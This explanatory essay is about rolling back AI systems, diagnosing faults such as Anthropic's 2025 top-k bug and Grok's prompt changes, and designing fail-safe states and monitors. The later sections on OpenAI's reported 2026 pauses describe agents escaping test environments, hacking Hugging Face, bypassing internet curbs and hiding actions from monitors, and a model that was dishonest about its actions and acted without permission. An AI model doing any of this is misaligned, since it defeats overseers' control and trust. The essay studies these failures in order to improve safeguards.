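People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens to this knowledge when the system changes. Workers labeled objects as defective or not with advice from an AI called Marvin, which made its mistakes on the same kind of object. After the workers learned to spot those objects, the researchers updated Marvin.

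When the update made Marvin more accurate but changed the kind of mistake it made, the teams did worse than they would have with no update. The workers had to learn the new pattern of mistakes before performance settled again. Updates that kept the old pattern improved the teams' results.

Bansal and colleagues studied updates, but a rollback can have the same effect on people who have adapted to the newer version. In a hypothetical example, an inspector uses an AI to help check 100 parts, of which 20 are red, 70 are large and blue, and 10 are small and blue. She is right 90% of the time when she judges a part herself. The old AI misjudges all the red parts and no others, while the new one misjudges only the small blue parts.

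| AI version | Parts she judges herself | AI's accuracy alone | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Red | 80% | 98% |
| New, just installed | Red | 90% | 88% |
| New, after she has adapted | Small blue | 90% | 99% |
| Old, just restored | Small blue | 80% | 79% |

The rollback lowers the team's accuracy by 20 percentage points, twice the drop in the AI's own accuracy. The user now trusts the AI on red parts, but the restored version gets all of them wrong. Before reverting, an operator could find these cases by running both versions on the same inputs and listing those that only the current version gets right. The operator could then warn users about them.

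The experiment's setting was much simpler than most uses of AI today. Marvin's mistakes followed a pattern that people could learn, whereas a chatbot's mistakes are often hard to predict, so its users may have less precise knowledge to lose. The harm also depends on how long the change was in place before it was reverted. Few people will have adapted to a change that lasts four days, as Anthropic's limit on answer length did, but many might adapt to one that lasts a month.

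Bansal and colleagues also simulated a retraining method that discourages new kinds of mistake but makes models somewhat less accurate. In a follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues tailored the training to individual users, which improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for some users. Such training can make the next update less disruptive, but it can't help with a version that already exists.

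Software can also come to depend on the new version. If a hotel chain has written a program to read the new version's booking summaries, restoring the old format can break the program, much as restoring an old policy can cause stored notes to be misread. The AI's operator may not know the program exists. Giving notice and running both versions for a while lets other companies adjust, but a dangerous fault may leave no time for either.

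In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again. GPT-5 remained the default, so this was only a partial reversal.

The users had a reasonable complaint. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its manner, so a sudden withdrawal could distress them however good the replacement was. They also knew things about their own use that OpenAI's tests could not measure.

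But their preference is poor evidence about safety. Four months earlier, test users had preferred the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew because it flattered people. If a newer model flatters less, some users will like it less for that reason. Optional access also tends to concentrate the risk, because the people most attached to a flattering model are the most likely to choose it.

The harm of a sudden withdrawal is a stronger reason for a transition period than for permanent access. OpenAI could have announced an end date in advance and let people compare the two models before it removed the old one. Even a well-planned ending may be painful for someone who relies on a chatbot for emotional support.

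## When a rollback hides the cause

An end to complaints after a rollback doesn't prove that the operator has found and removed the faulty change, though operators tend to conclude that it does. A new version usually contains many changes, and the rollback doesn't show which of them did the damage. The new version may also have only exposed an older fault, which is still there after the rollback. Sometimes complaints would have fallen anyway.

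### The fault behind a workaround

Anthropic traced a fault of this older kind in its Claude models in 2025. Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates the probability of every possible next token, then picks one at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token.

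Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a problem its engineers noticed on Google's TPU chips in December 2024. At temperature zero, the most likely token was sometimes missing from the candidates. The engineers added a workaround but didn't identify the cause until the following August.

The bug was a rounding problem. Claude calculates probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, was converting some steps to the more precise 32-bit format. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely. In a simplified example, one step finds that the highest probability is 0.401, and the next keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.401. If the second step uses 16-bit numbers, it rounds the top token's probability to roughly 0.4004 and discards that token.

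In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic released a rewrite of this code that fixed the rounding problem. Because the cause seemed to be gone, the rewrite also removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. Claude used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly and is supposed to make mistakes only about unlikely ones. For some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), it returned completely wrong results.

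Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. For Sonnet 4, it investigated at length without reproducing the fault, then rolled back the change as a precaution. It doesn't give the date of that rollback.

These rollbacks probably hid the fault again. Anthropic doesn't describe exactly what it restored, but the code before the rewrite contained the workaround. Leaving the rounding problem aside, there were four possible combinations:

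| | Workaround in place | Workaround removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Approximate top-k** | Fault hidden | Fault appears |
| **Exact top-k** | No fault | No fault |

The rollback moved Claude from the top right of this table to the top left. An engineer who stopped investigating there would have blamed the rewrite, which had fixed a real error, and left the faulty operation in use. Anthropic kept looking and found that exact top-k slowed the chips less than it once had, so it switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also began working with the compiler's developers on a fix.

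The fault was hard to trace because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. It also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

### Three faults at once

Anthropic was dealing with two other faults in the same weeks:

| Fault | Began | Where Anthropic confirmed it | How Anthropic ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Repaired forward from 4 September; finished on its own platform by 16 September |
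| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Rolled back on 2 September |
| Wrong results from approximate top-k | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 (suspected in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4) | Rolled back model by model, then replaced with exact top-k |

The routing fault shows how a rollback could have misled Anthropic. The fault at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change. If it had done so and reverted the change, the share would presumably have dropped back towards 0.8%. Most complaints would have stopped, but the original fault would have remained.

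A faulty setting caused the stray characters by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English question might get an answer with a Thai word in it. In the two Opus models this stopped on 28 August, five days before the rollback, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. If Anthropic had rolled back those models on 28 August, the rollback would have appeared to fix the problem.

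On 4 September, Anthropic both began repairing the routing and rolled back Haiku 3.5, so a count of all complaints about Claude couldn't have separated the effects of the two changes. Some complaints may have had other causes, since InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's head of reliability as saying that the service had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Anthropic's own tests helped little, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer.

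Sonnet 4 is the hardest case to interpret because it had two confirmed faults and a suspected third. An improvement in September could have come from ending any of them. After Anthropic rolled back the sampling code, it could no longer use live traffic to determine whether the top-k fault had ever been present in that model.

Failing to reproduce a fault is also weaker evidence of its absence than it seems. If a fault affects one request in 1,000 at random, a test of 1,000 requests will miss it 37% of the time, and an engineer needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the fault appears only at certain batch sizes and the test uses others, the test won't find it however many requests it includes.

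### Complaints that fall by themselves

Teams usually revert on a bad day, and an unusually bad day tends to be followed by a better one, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a service gets an average of 10 complaints a day, and its team reverts a recent change on a day with 18. If the change was harmless, the team should still expect about 10 complaints the next day, a 44% drop that the rollback did not cause.

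If complaints arrive independently, chance alone produces 18 or more on about 1.4% of days, or roughly five days a year. A team that reverted something on each of those days would see fewer than 18 complaints the next day about 99 times in 100, so its rollbacks would seem to work even if none had any effect. Real complaints also cluster, because people who read about a problem start looking for it, so such extreme days are probably more common than this.

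A run of bad days is much better evidence than a single bad day. Chance would produce 54 or more complaints over three given days, an average of 18 a day, about once in 20,000 times. But if the change is faulty, waiting three days to be sure means three more days of harm.

The team could instead revert the change for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two halves. If the change is harmless, each half should produce about 5 complaints a day. If it causes 8 extra complaints a day across the whole service, the reverted half should still produce about 5, but the half that kept the change should produce about 9. One day isn't enough to tell these cases apart. After four days of a harmful change, the totals would be around 20 and 36, a gap that seldom occurs by chance. By then the half that kept the change would have made about 16 extra complaints, which is acceptable if they are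 about clumsy answers but not if they are about leaked customer data.

### Grok's prompt in February, May and July 2025

xAI corrected Grok's prompt after incidents in February, May and July 2025. Each time it removed the text it blamed, but it is less clear whether it corrected whatever had let the text in.

In February, users of X noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reverted it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that "the system is working as it should". He had a point, since users could read the prompt and caught the problem, but one person had still been able to change the live prompt alone.

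Someone changed Grok's prompt without review again in May, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide". VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes a statement in which xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI didn't say who had made the change or how it got past the review.

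In July, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked Grok's antisemitic posts to the published line about politically incorrect claims. xAI instead blamed old instructions that an update had added. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints much of xAI's statement, in which the company says its engineers tested those instructions by ablation and picked out three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human. xAI concluded that together these lines led Grok to echo extremism already in a thread.

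xAI did more to investigate the cause than simply roll back Grok's instructions. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reposts xAI's statement, includes the company's description of deleting the instructions and then simulating the posts and threads that had triggered Grok's behavior. But xAI gave no figures for the ablations or the simulations. Its statement also doesn't mention the published line that NPR suspected, although xAI removed that line in the same week. Outsiders can't tell how much that line and the deleted instructions each contributed.

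xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, a claim that is also hard to check. Another model might have followed the same instructions without praising Hitler, which xAI could have tested. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation that compared the incidents, pointed to Grok's training material as well as its instructions. Correcting a prompt wouldn't fix a weakness that came from training.

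xAI's promise to publish the prompts also turned out to cover less than it seemed to. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the line about offending people didn't appear anywhere in the history of prompts xAI had published. Users who had spotted the bad line in February had no chance of spotting this one.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. Restoring the prompt might have shown whether that instruction was harmful by itself, but xAI had by then rebuilt the system around it. The same day, Willison (2025) quoted xAI on further problems with Grok 4, which xAI was again addressing by adjusting the prompts. One new line told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

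xAI may have had no reliable check that the text Grok received was the text xAI had approved, which could explain all three incidents. In February and May an employee changed the text, and in July a software update did. Stricter rules about who may edit the prompt might not have stopped the July fault, because the old instructions could reach Grok without anyone editing the prompt. A program that compared a hash of the final text with a hash of the approved text could have caught it. xAI has not published enough about its procedures to confirm a shared cause, and the incidents could have been three unrelated mistakes.

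An unreviewed change to Grok's system prompt could weaken a safeguard as well as alter the model's tone. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists system prompts among the safeguards that make the company's models refuse dangerous requests.

### Keeping the fault available for study

Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, a software engineer's critique of the SEC's findings on Knight, argues that an organisation has to explain how an accident happened before it can prevent the next one. It warns against explanations of the form "if only they had", because they describe events that didn't happen and leave out why people acted as they did. A successful rollback makes such explanations very tempting. For example, it's true that Haiku 3.5 would have been fine in September if Anthropic hadn't released its rewrite, but knowing this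 doesn't help anyone find the top-k fault.

Engineers need the faulty version to find the cause. Before reverting, the operator should save the model, the prompt exactly as the model received it, the filters and settings, the versions of the compiler and other supporting software, and the logs. The easiest way is often to take one machine out of service and leave it unchanged while the others revert.

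Engineers can then replay recorded requests on both versions, but regression to the mean can mislead them here too. Suppose each version fails at random on 10% of requests. The team collects 100 requests that failed on the new version and runs them on the old one, where about 90 succeed. About 90 would also have succeeded on a second try with the new version, so the result doesn't show that the old version fixed the failures.

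To compare two versions fairly, engineers should run every request on both, preferably several times, and include ordinary requests as well as ones that went wrong. If 40 of 1,000 requests fail only on the new version and 10 fail only on the old one, the new version is almost certainly worse, because two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 times. The test also has to recreate the original conditions, including batch size. When testing an agent, engineers should use recorded replies from its tools, because live calls could send real payments.

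Outsiders can sometimes compare past prompts as well. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under several of its past prompts. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the 16 May prompt but named the left under the early July one. The questions were the same, so the prompt is the likely reason for the difference, provided the underlying model hadn't changed. But the reporters could test only the prompts they had, and the published history didn't include the old instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behavior in July.

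Replay can show that the new version is worse without showing which change is responsible. To find the cause, engineers can reintroduce the changes one at a time in an isolated copy of the system, much as Anthropic later tested Claude Code's prompt line by line. Switching a change on and off in random order helps to rule out coincidence. If engineers run eight test periods, four with the change and four without, and the four worst are the four with it, the chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 70. Testing one change at a time can still miss a fault that another change hides. If Anthropic had reintroduced its rewrite but kept the workaround, the top-k fault would have stayed hidden.

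An operator should also record "the harm has stopped" and "we can reproduce the cause" as separate milestones, and keep the incident open until both are met. For some incidents, as with Sonnet 4, the operator will never reproduce the cause. In that case, the operator can record what remains unexplained, put someone in charge of it, and require extra tests before anyone releases the suspect change again.

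A workaround needs similar treatment, because it can stay in place after everyone has forgotten why it was added. Ideally, the operator has an automated test that removes the workaround and checks whether the fault comes back. InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who complained that the test code in Anthropic's report only printed its results and didn't work as an automated test. Anthropic published only extracts, so it may have had better tests elsewhere. But a test that looked for the most likely token across many batch sizes, with the workaround removed, might have caught the top-k fault before the August release.

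### When stopping the harm destroys evidence

Reliability engineers would reply that stopping the harm comes first. An operator can revert a change without understanding the fault, and users shouldn't suffer while engineers investigate. Kitchen Soap treats returning to the last working version as an unsurprising response to trouble after a release, even though doing so made Knight's losses worse.

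They are right in most cases, and saving the evidence need not delay the rollback much. In the earlier example of a change that makes an extra 3% of a million hourly requests fail, spending ten minutes copying logs before the rollback would cause 5,000 more failures. Setting aside one unchanged machine would cause almost none.

Ending the harm and finding its cause conflict when a fault appears only under live conditions, as the top-k fault may have done in Sonnet 4. Reverting everyone ends the harm but removes the only place engineers could observe the fault. If the model only writes text, the operator can revert and then run the faulty version in shadow mode. An agent is harder to run this way because its later steps depend on what its earlier ones did. If the fault could leak data or endanger someone, the operator should revert at once and accept that it may never find the cause.

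Protecting user privacy can also make the cause harder to find, because the best evidence is often what people wrote to the system. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. It acknowledges that these limits protected users but kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. xAI had an easier task in July because Grok's worst answers were public posts on X. xAI notes in its framework that most people use AI privately, which makes it harder for outsiders to report problems.

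An operator can get some of this evidence without reading conversations. For instance, software can count how many answers to English questions contain Thai characters and pass on only the total. Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, though such a check finds only faults that someone has thought to count. Users can also send in examples, as Anthropic asks them to, but they will report only what they notice, and they may not see a flattering answer as a fault.

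Keeping every conversation would make faults easier to diagnose, but it would expose all users to a greater risk of leaks for the sake of occasional investigations. A better compromise is to keep a small sample for a short, stated period and strictly limit who can read it. The operator should set those terms before anything goes wrong, because engineers will want to see everything during an incident, and users can't consent to that retroactively.

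## Fail-safe states when no earlier version can be trusted

If an operator can't find the cause of a fault but can reproduce it, the operator can test its saved versions and restore the newest one that passes. If it can't reproduce the fault either, it can't tell which earlier versions share it. Going further back is then guesswork, and each step back also removes security fixes.

Some faults are older than any version worth restoring. The top-k fault in Claude had probably been there for at least eight months before Anthropic noticed it. Other versions have a clean record, but only under conditions that have since changed. Knight Capital's old router, for example, had worked for years until flagged orders began to arrive. A new kind of system may have no predecessor that does the same job.

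When no earlier version can be trusted, the operator needs a fail-safe state. EU law will require some high-risk systems to have a stop function that leaves them in a safe state. Choosing that state is hard because restricting a system can hurt people too.

### When the safety check itself breaks

Suppose a general chatbot receives 100,000 messages an hour, and its safety filter rightly blocks 100 of them. If the filter crashes and fails open, those 100 messages reach the model, which may still refuse some of them. If it fails closed, the chatbot also turns away the other 99,900.

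Let *p* be the share of messages the filter ought to block, *L* the average harm from letting one of those through, and *C* the harm from refusing an ordinary message. Failing closed does less harm when:

**p × L > (1 − p) × C**

Here *p* is 0.001, so failing closed is better only if letting a bad message through is more than 999 times as harmful as refusing an ordinary one. That is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for an insult. An average value of *L* hides this difference, so the operator would do better to choose separately for each subject, failing closed on dangerous biology and open on most other things.

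Sorting messages by subject normally takes a classifier, which may be the part that broke. A simple word list sorts badly and is easy to evade, but it works without the classifier. Some students would be unable to get help with their biology homework for an hour, which seems acceptable.

Two tools on the same hospital ward may need different fail-safe states. One might be an AI that suggests drug doses, with a filter that checks each dose against the patient's allergies and kidney function. If the filter fails open, doctors see unchecked doses that look exactly like checked ones. If it fails closed, they get no suggestions and go back to reference books and the pharmacist. Failing closed is clearly better, provided a pharmacist is still available overnight.

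A second AI watches patients' records for early signs of sepsis, and its filter suppresses unreliable alerts. If this filter fails closed, it suppresses every alert, and nurses would normally take the lack of alerts as good news. It should fail open and let every alert through, even if nurses get too many for a while. Whichever way a check fails, staff need a clear notice that it has failed.

Google's Gemini service in effect failed closed in February 2026, when customers got errors while the safety filter was disrupted. After an earlier outage, in June 2025, Google said it would isolate the functions of Service Control so that they fail open. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where the worst result is that some customers exceed their limits, but it would be much riskier for the check on whether a request is authorised.

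### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes Simplex, a precise method in control engineering for deciding when a system should fall back. A complex controller runs the system as long as things go well. A monitor switches between it and a simple controller, which performs worse but which engineers can verify thoroughly.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller flies the aircraft, but only in conditions where the secondary controller could keep it stable.

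The monitor must switch early enough for the simple controller to succeed. Let *S* be the set of safe states. The recovery region *R* contains every state from which the simple controller, if it took over immediately, would keep the system inside *S* from then on. Let *Reach(x, Δ)* be all the states that the complex controller could bring about, starting from state *x*, in the time *Δ* before the monitor can next step in. The monitor may leave the complex controller in charge only if:

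**Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R**

The simple controller must still be able to recover from whatever the complex one does before the next check. If this condition fails, the monitor immediately switches to the simple controller. The switch comes in time because the previous check guaranteed that the current state would be inside *R*. The argument doesn't depend on the complex controller being correct, or even on anyone understanding it, which is why it appeals to people who work on AI.

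For example, suppose a car's simple controller only brakes, at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, so *R* contains every position at that speed that is at least 40 metres from an obstacle ahead. But if the monitor checks every half second, and the complex controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the car could travel 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 metres per second before the next check. It would then need another 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller when the gap falls below about 57 metres. If it waited until the gap was 40 metres, the car could be too close to stop by the next check.

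For a car, two numbers describe the state, and school physics is enough to calculate the safe set. For a simple industrial process, engineers can calculate the safe set from the equations of motion. A language model's state includes the conversation, its memory, the files it has changed and whatever people have done because of its answers. No equation predicts how this state will develop, and people disagree about where the safe set ends. When GPT-4o encouraged someone's delusion over several days, the person's beliefs were part of the state, and there may have been no reply that would have brought the person back.

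An agent can also cross the boundary in one step. Unlike a car, which can't jump 50 metres between checks, an agent with a payment tool can empty an account in a single call. *Reach(x, Δ)* then includes everything the agent's permissions allow, so the condition fails from the start.

An operator can get closer to Simplex by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose the travel company's agent can issue at most ten refunds in any five minutes, each of up to $200, so it can wrongly pay out no more than $2,000 in that time. Suppose also that separate software holds the agent's emails for five minutes. A monitor that checks every two minutes can then stop the agent and delete any bad email before it is sent, but nobody can prove that the monitor will recognise a bad email. Software outside the model has to enforce the limits, since a faulty model might not follow them.

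The fallback needs the same scrutiny. A fixed message that the service is unavailable is about as simple as a controller can be. An older language model may be a good substitute, but it is complex, and no one has verified it in Sha's sense.

### A car that pulled over and phones that stayed put

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles per hour.

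Pulling over was the fail-safe, because getting out of traffic after a minor collision protects the passengers and everyone behind the car. According to the recall notice that Cruise filed the following month, the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. It therefore pulled over, which is suitable only when nothing is underneath the car. In Sha's terms, the monitor misjudged the state, and the car was outside the region where that fallback was safe.

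The car had already stopped, and staying there would have been safer than what its fail-safe did next. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so they would stay stopped after certain collisions. A stopped car can also cause harm, for example by blocking an ambulance.

An AI agent's fail-safe could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the travel company's agent cancels all half-finished bookings whenever it detects an error. If the error is that it has mistaken confirmed bookings for half-finished ones, it will cancel people's flights. A better fail-safe would pause the agent and leave the cancellations to a person who has looked at the bookings.

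In the Optus failure in Australia, by contrast, the fail-safe didn't start. On 18 September 2025, a firewall upgrade at Optus, one of the country's largest phone companies, stopped many emergency calls from connecting for about 13 hours. Officials investigated deaths among the people affected. Australian phones are supposed to use another company's network for an emergency call when their own is unavailable. But ordinary calls still worked and Optus's masts kept transmitting, so phones reportedly treated the network as available and didn't switch.

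A total outage would probably have done less damage to emergency calls, because phones would have searched for another network. The fallback depended on whether there was a signal, but it should have depended on whether an emergency call could get through. An AI service has the same flaw if it switches to a backup filter only when the main one stops responding, because a filter that has lost its blocklist still responds but approves everything. To catch this, the operator can send the filter a message it should block once every minute and switch to the backup if the message gets through.

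### Restricting a service by degrees

O'Brien, Ee and Williams made an early case for planning such responses in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which adapts incident response from cybersecurity to advanced AI models. Short of withdrawing a model altogether, a developer that discovers a danger after release can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its capabilities, or forbid certain uses. They advised developers to keep control over access, have a team ready, and warn customers beforehand that such restrictions may happen. They excluded open-weight models, on which developers cannot enforce most of these measures.

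For a service that includes agents, the main options are:

| Restriction | What users keep | What it prevents | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Searches, summaries and advice | New payments, deletions and messages | The agent can still reveal what it reads, even in a search query |
| Human approval | Every function, more slowly | Harmful actions that a reviewer recognises | Reviewers tire, and may see only one step at a time |
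| Substitute model | Most functions, perhaps less well | Faults peculiar to the current model | A related model may share the fault |
| Restricted users | Full service for a few people | Misuse by everyone else | Faults that appear without any misuse |
| Shutdown | Nothing | Any further action by the system | Unfinished work, and people who depended on the service |

The options get broadly more drastic down the table, but the first one isn't always the right place to start. Restricting GPT-4o to read-only tools would not have stopped its flattery, which was entirely in its text. Substituting another model would have helped, and the rollback in effect did that. An operator that doesn't know the cause of a failure may have to combine several restrictions and lift them one at a time.

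Requiring human approval for every action takes more staff than it might seem. If a company's agents take 2,000 actions an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, the company needs 17 reviewers. If only the 5% of actions that can't be reversed need approval, one person can just about keep up. An operator therefore has to classify actions before the emergency, as Tallam proposes for rollbacks.

Shutdown also needs preparation. If the operator stops an agent after it has charged a customer but before it has booked her flight, she has paid for a seat she doesn't have. The operator could instead refuse new tasks and give running ones a few minutes to reach a safe stopping point, unless the agent is doing harm that must be stopped immediately.

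### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI used most of these options in 2026, generally for models that it was still developing or testing:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal use of a long-running model | Limited access under new monitoring |
| July and August | Research runs that could execute code, and some training | Smaller runs continued while the largest waited |
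| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training resumed without internet access |
| 28 September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The first and best-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests hadn't covered, and OpenAI paused access. Older models would have been poor replacements because they tended to give up when they met an obstacle, which made them safer but less useful.

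OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to a sequence that isn't. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

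The replay was a favourable test, because the safeguards were developed in response to failures like the ones in it. OpenAI also gives no counts. One of the actions it rated as minor was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. The user who decides whether a paused session continues is usually the person who wants the task finished. Still, OpenAI restored access only after testing the repair, and kept that access limited.

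In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing, while the largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, remained paused. The restriction was graded, with the tightest limits on the runs that could do the most damage.

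The September pause followed another containment failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished or partly trained model to get answers.

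The run should have stopped automatically, but as with Optus, the fallback existed and didn't start. Staff were then unsure whether the run should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes the central stop service that OpenAI has since introduced for research models, which fails closed by blocking all their requests if the service itself fails.

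OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though its reward signal had already penalised this behaviour. Reverting to an earlier saved copy might not have helped. If the penalty was correct and the model did it anyway, any saved copy could have had the same tendency, and OpenAI would have had no obvious correction to make.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after pausing them, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had set two conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the security gap and to attack its own defences to look for others. The teams of AI agents it used for these attacks found previously unknown flaws and escaped their restricted environments.

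OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed. According to the statement in The Tribune, it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This assurance is narrow because it does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or routes that the monitors would notice, and after September, noticing alone is not very reassuring.

Training resumed in a restricted mode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, models now work with a stored copy of web pages, and OpenAI will keep them offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be. It devised this mode after the incident, so the mode wasn't available as a fail-safe state then, but it could become one for any later training that uses the internet.

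GPT-6.1 Astra was a simpler problem because OpenAI found the fault before release. It was a different model from the one in the September incident, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. Astra was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

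GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, stayed in use. Withholding the update gave customers the same result as a perfect rollback, with no stored data to convert and no habits to unlearn. But the comparison showed only that the newer model was worse in these respects, not that the older one was good enough.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the decision to scrap the prior release, so it in effect kept the old version while it developed a repaired one. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the underlying problem in place. He said developers therefore need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests,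 and he also wanted independent oversight of decisions like OpenAI's.

A model that its developer withholds from the public can still do harm inside the company, where the July and September incidents both began. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house doesn't eliminate the risk, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Much then depends on internal monitoring. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that neither organisation had verified the fixes.

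## What change control in critical infrastructure and AI law requires

OpenAI decided for itself when each of its 2026 pauses began and ended. An airline with a faulty flight computer has much less freedom. In November 2025, European and US regulators ordered airlines to roll back a recent version of the flight-control software on thousands of Airbus aircraft.

### The A320 reversion

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose pitched down without a command. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to the investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025). The French investigation agency, BEA, reports in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the dive lasted four to five seconds. The dive probably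 happened as control passed between the plane's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that make it pitch and roll.

The US National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation, but Airbus found the fault. *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the Sun, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts. It ruled out all of them except a high-energy particle flipping a bit in the computer's memory from 0 to 1 or back. Aircraft designers know about this hazard. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that they usually have several channels do the same calculation and outvote any channel that disagrees. Airbus concluded that one software version, L104, left one type of ELAC vulnerable. In the worst case, a flipped bit could move the elevators far enough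 to overload the aircraft's structure.

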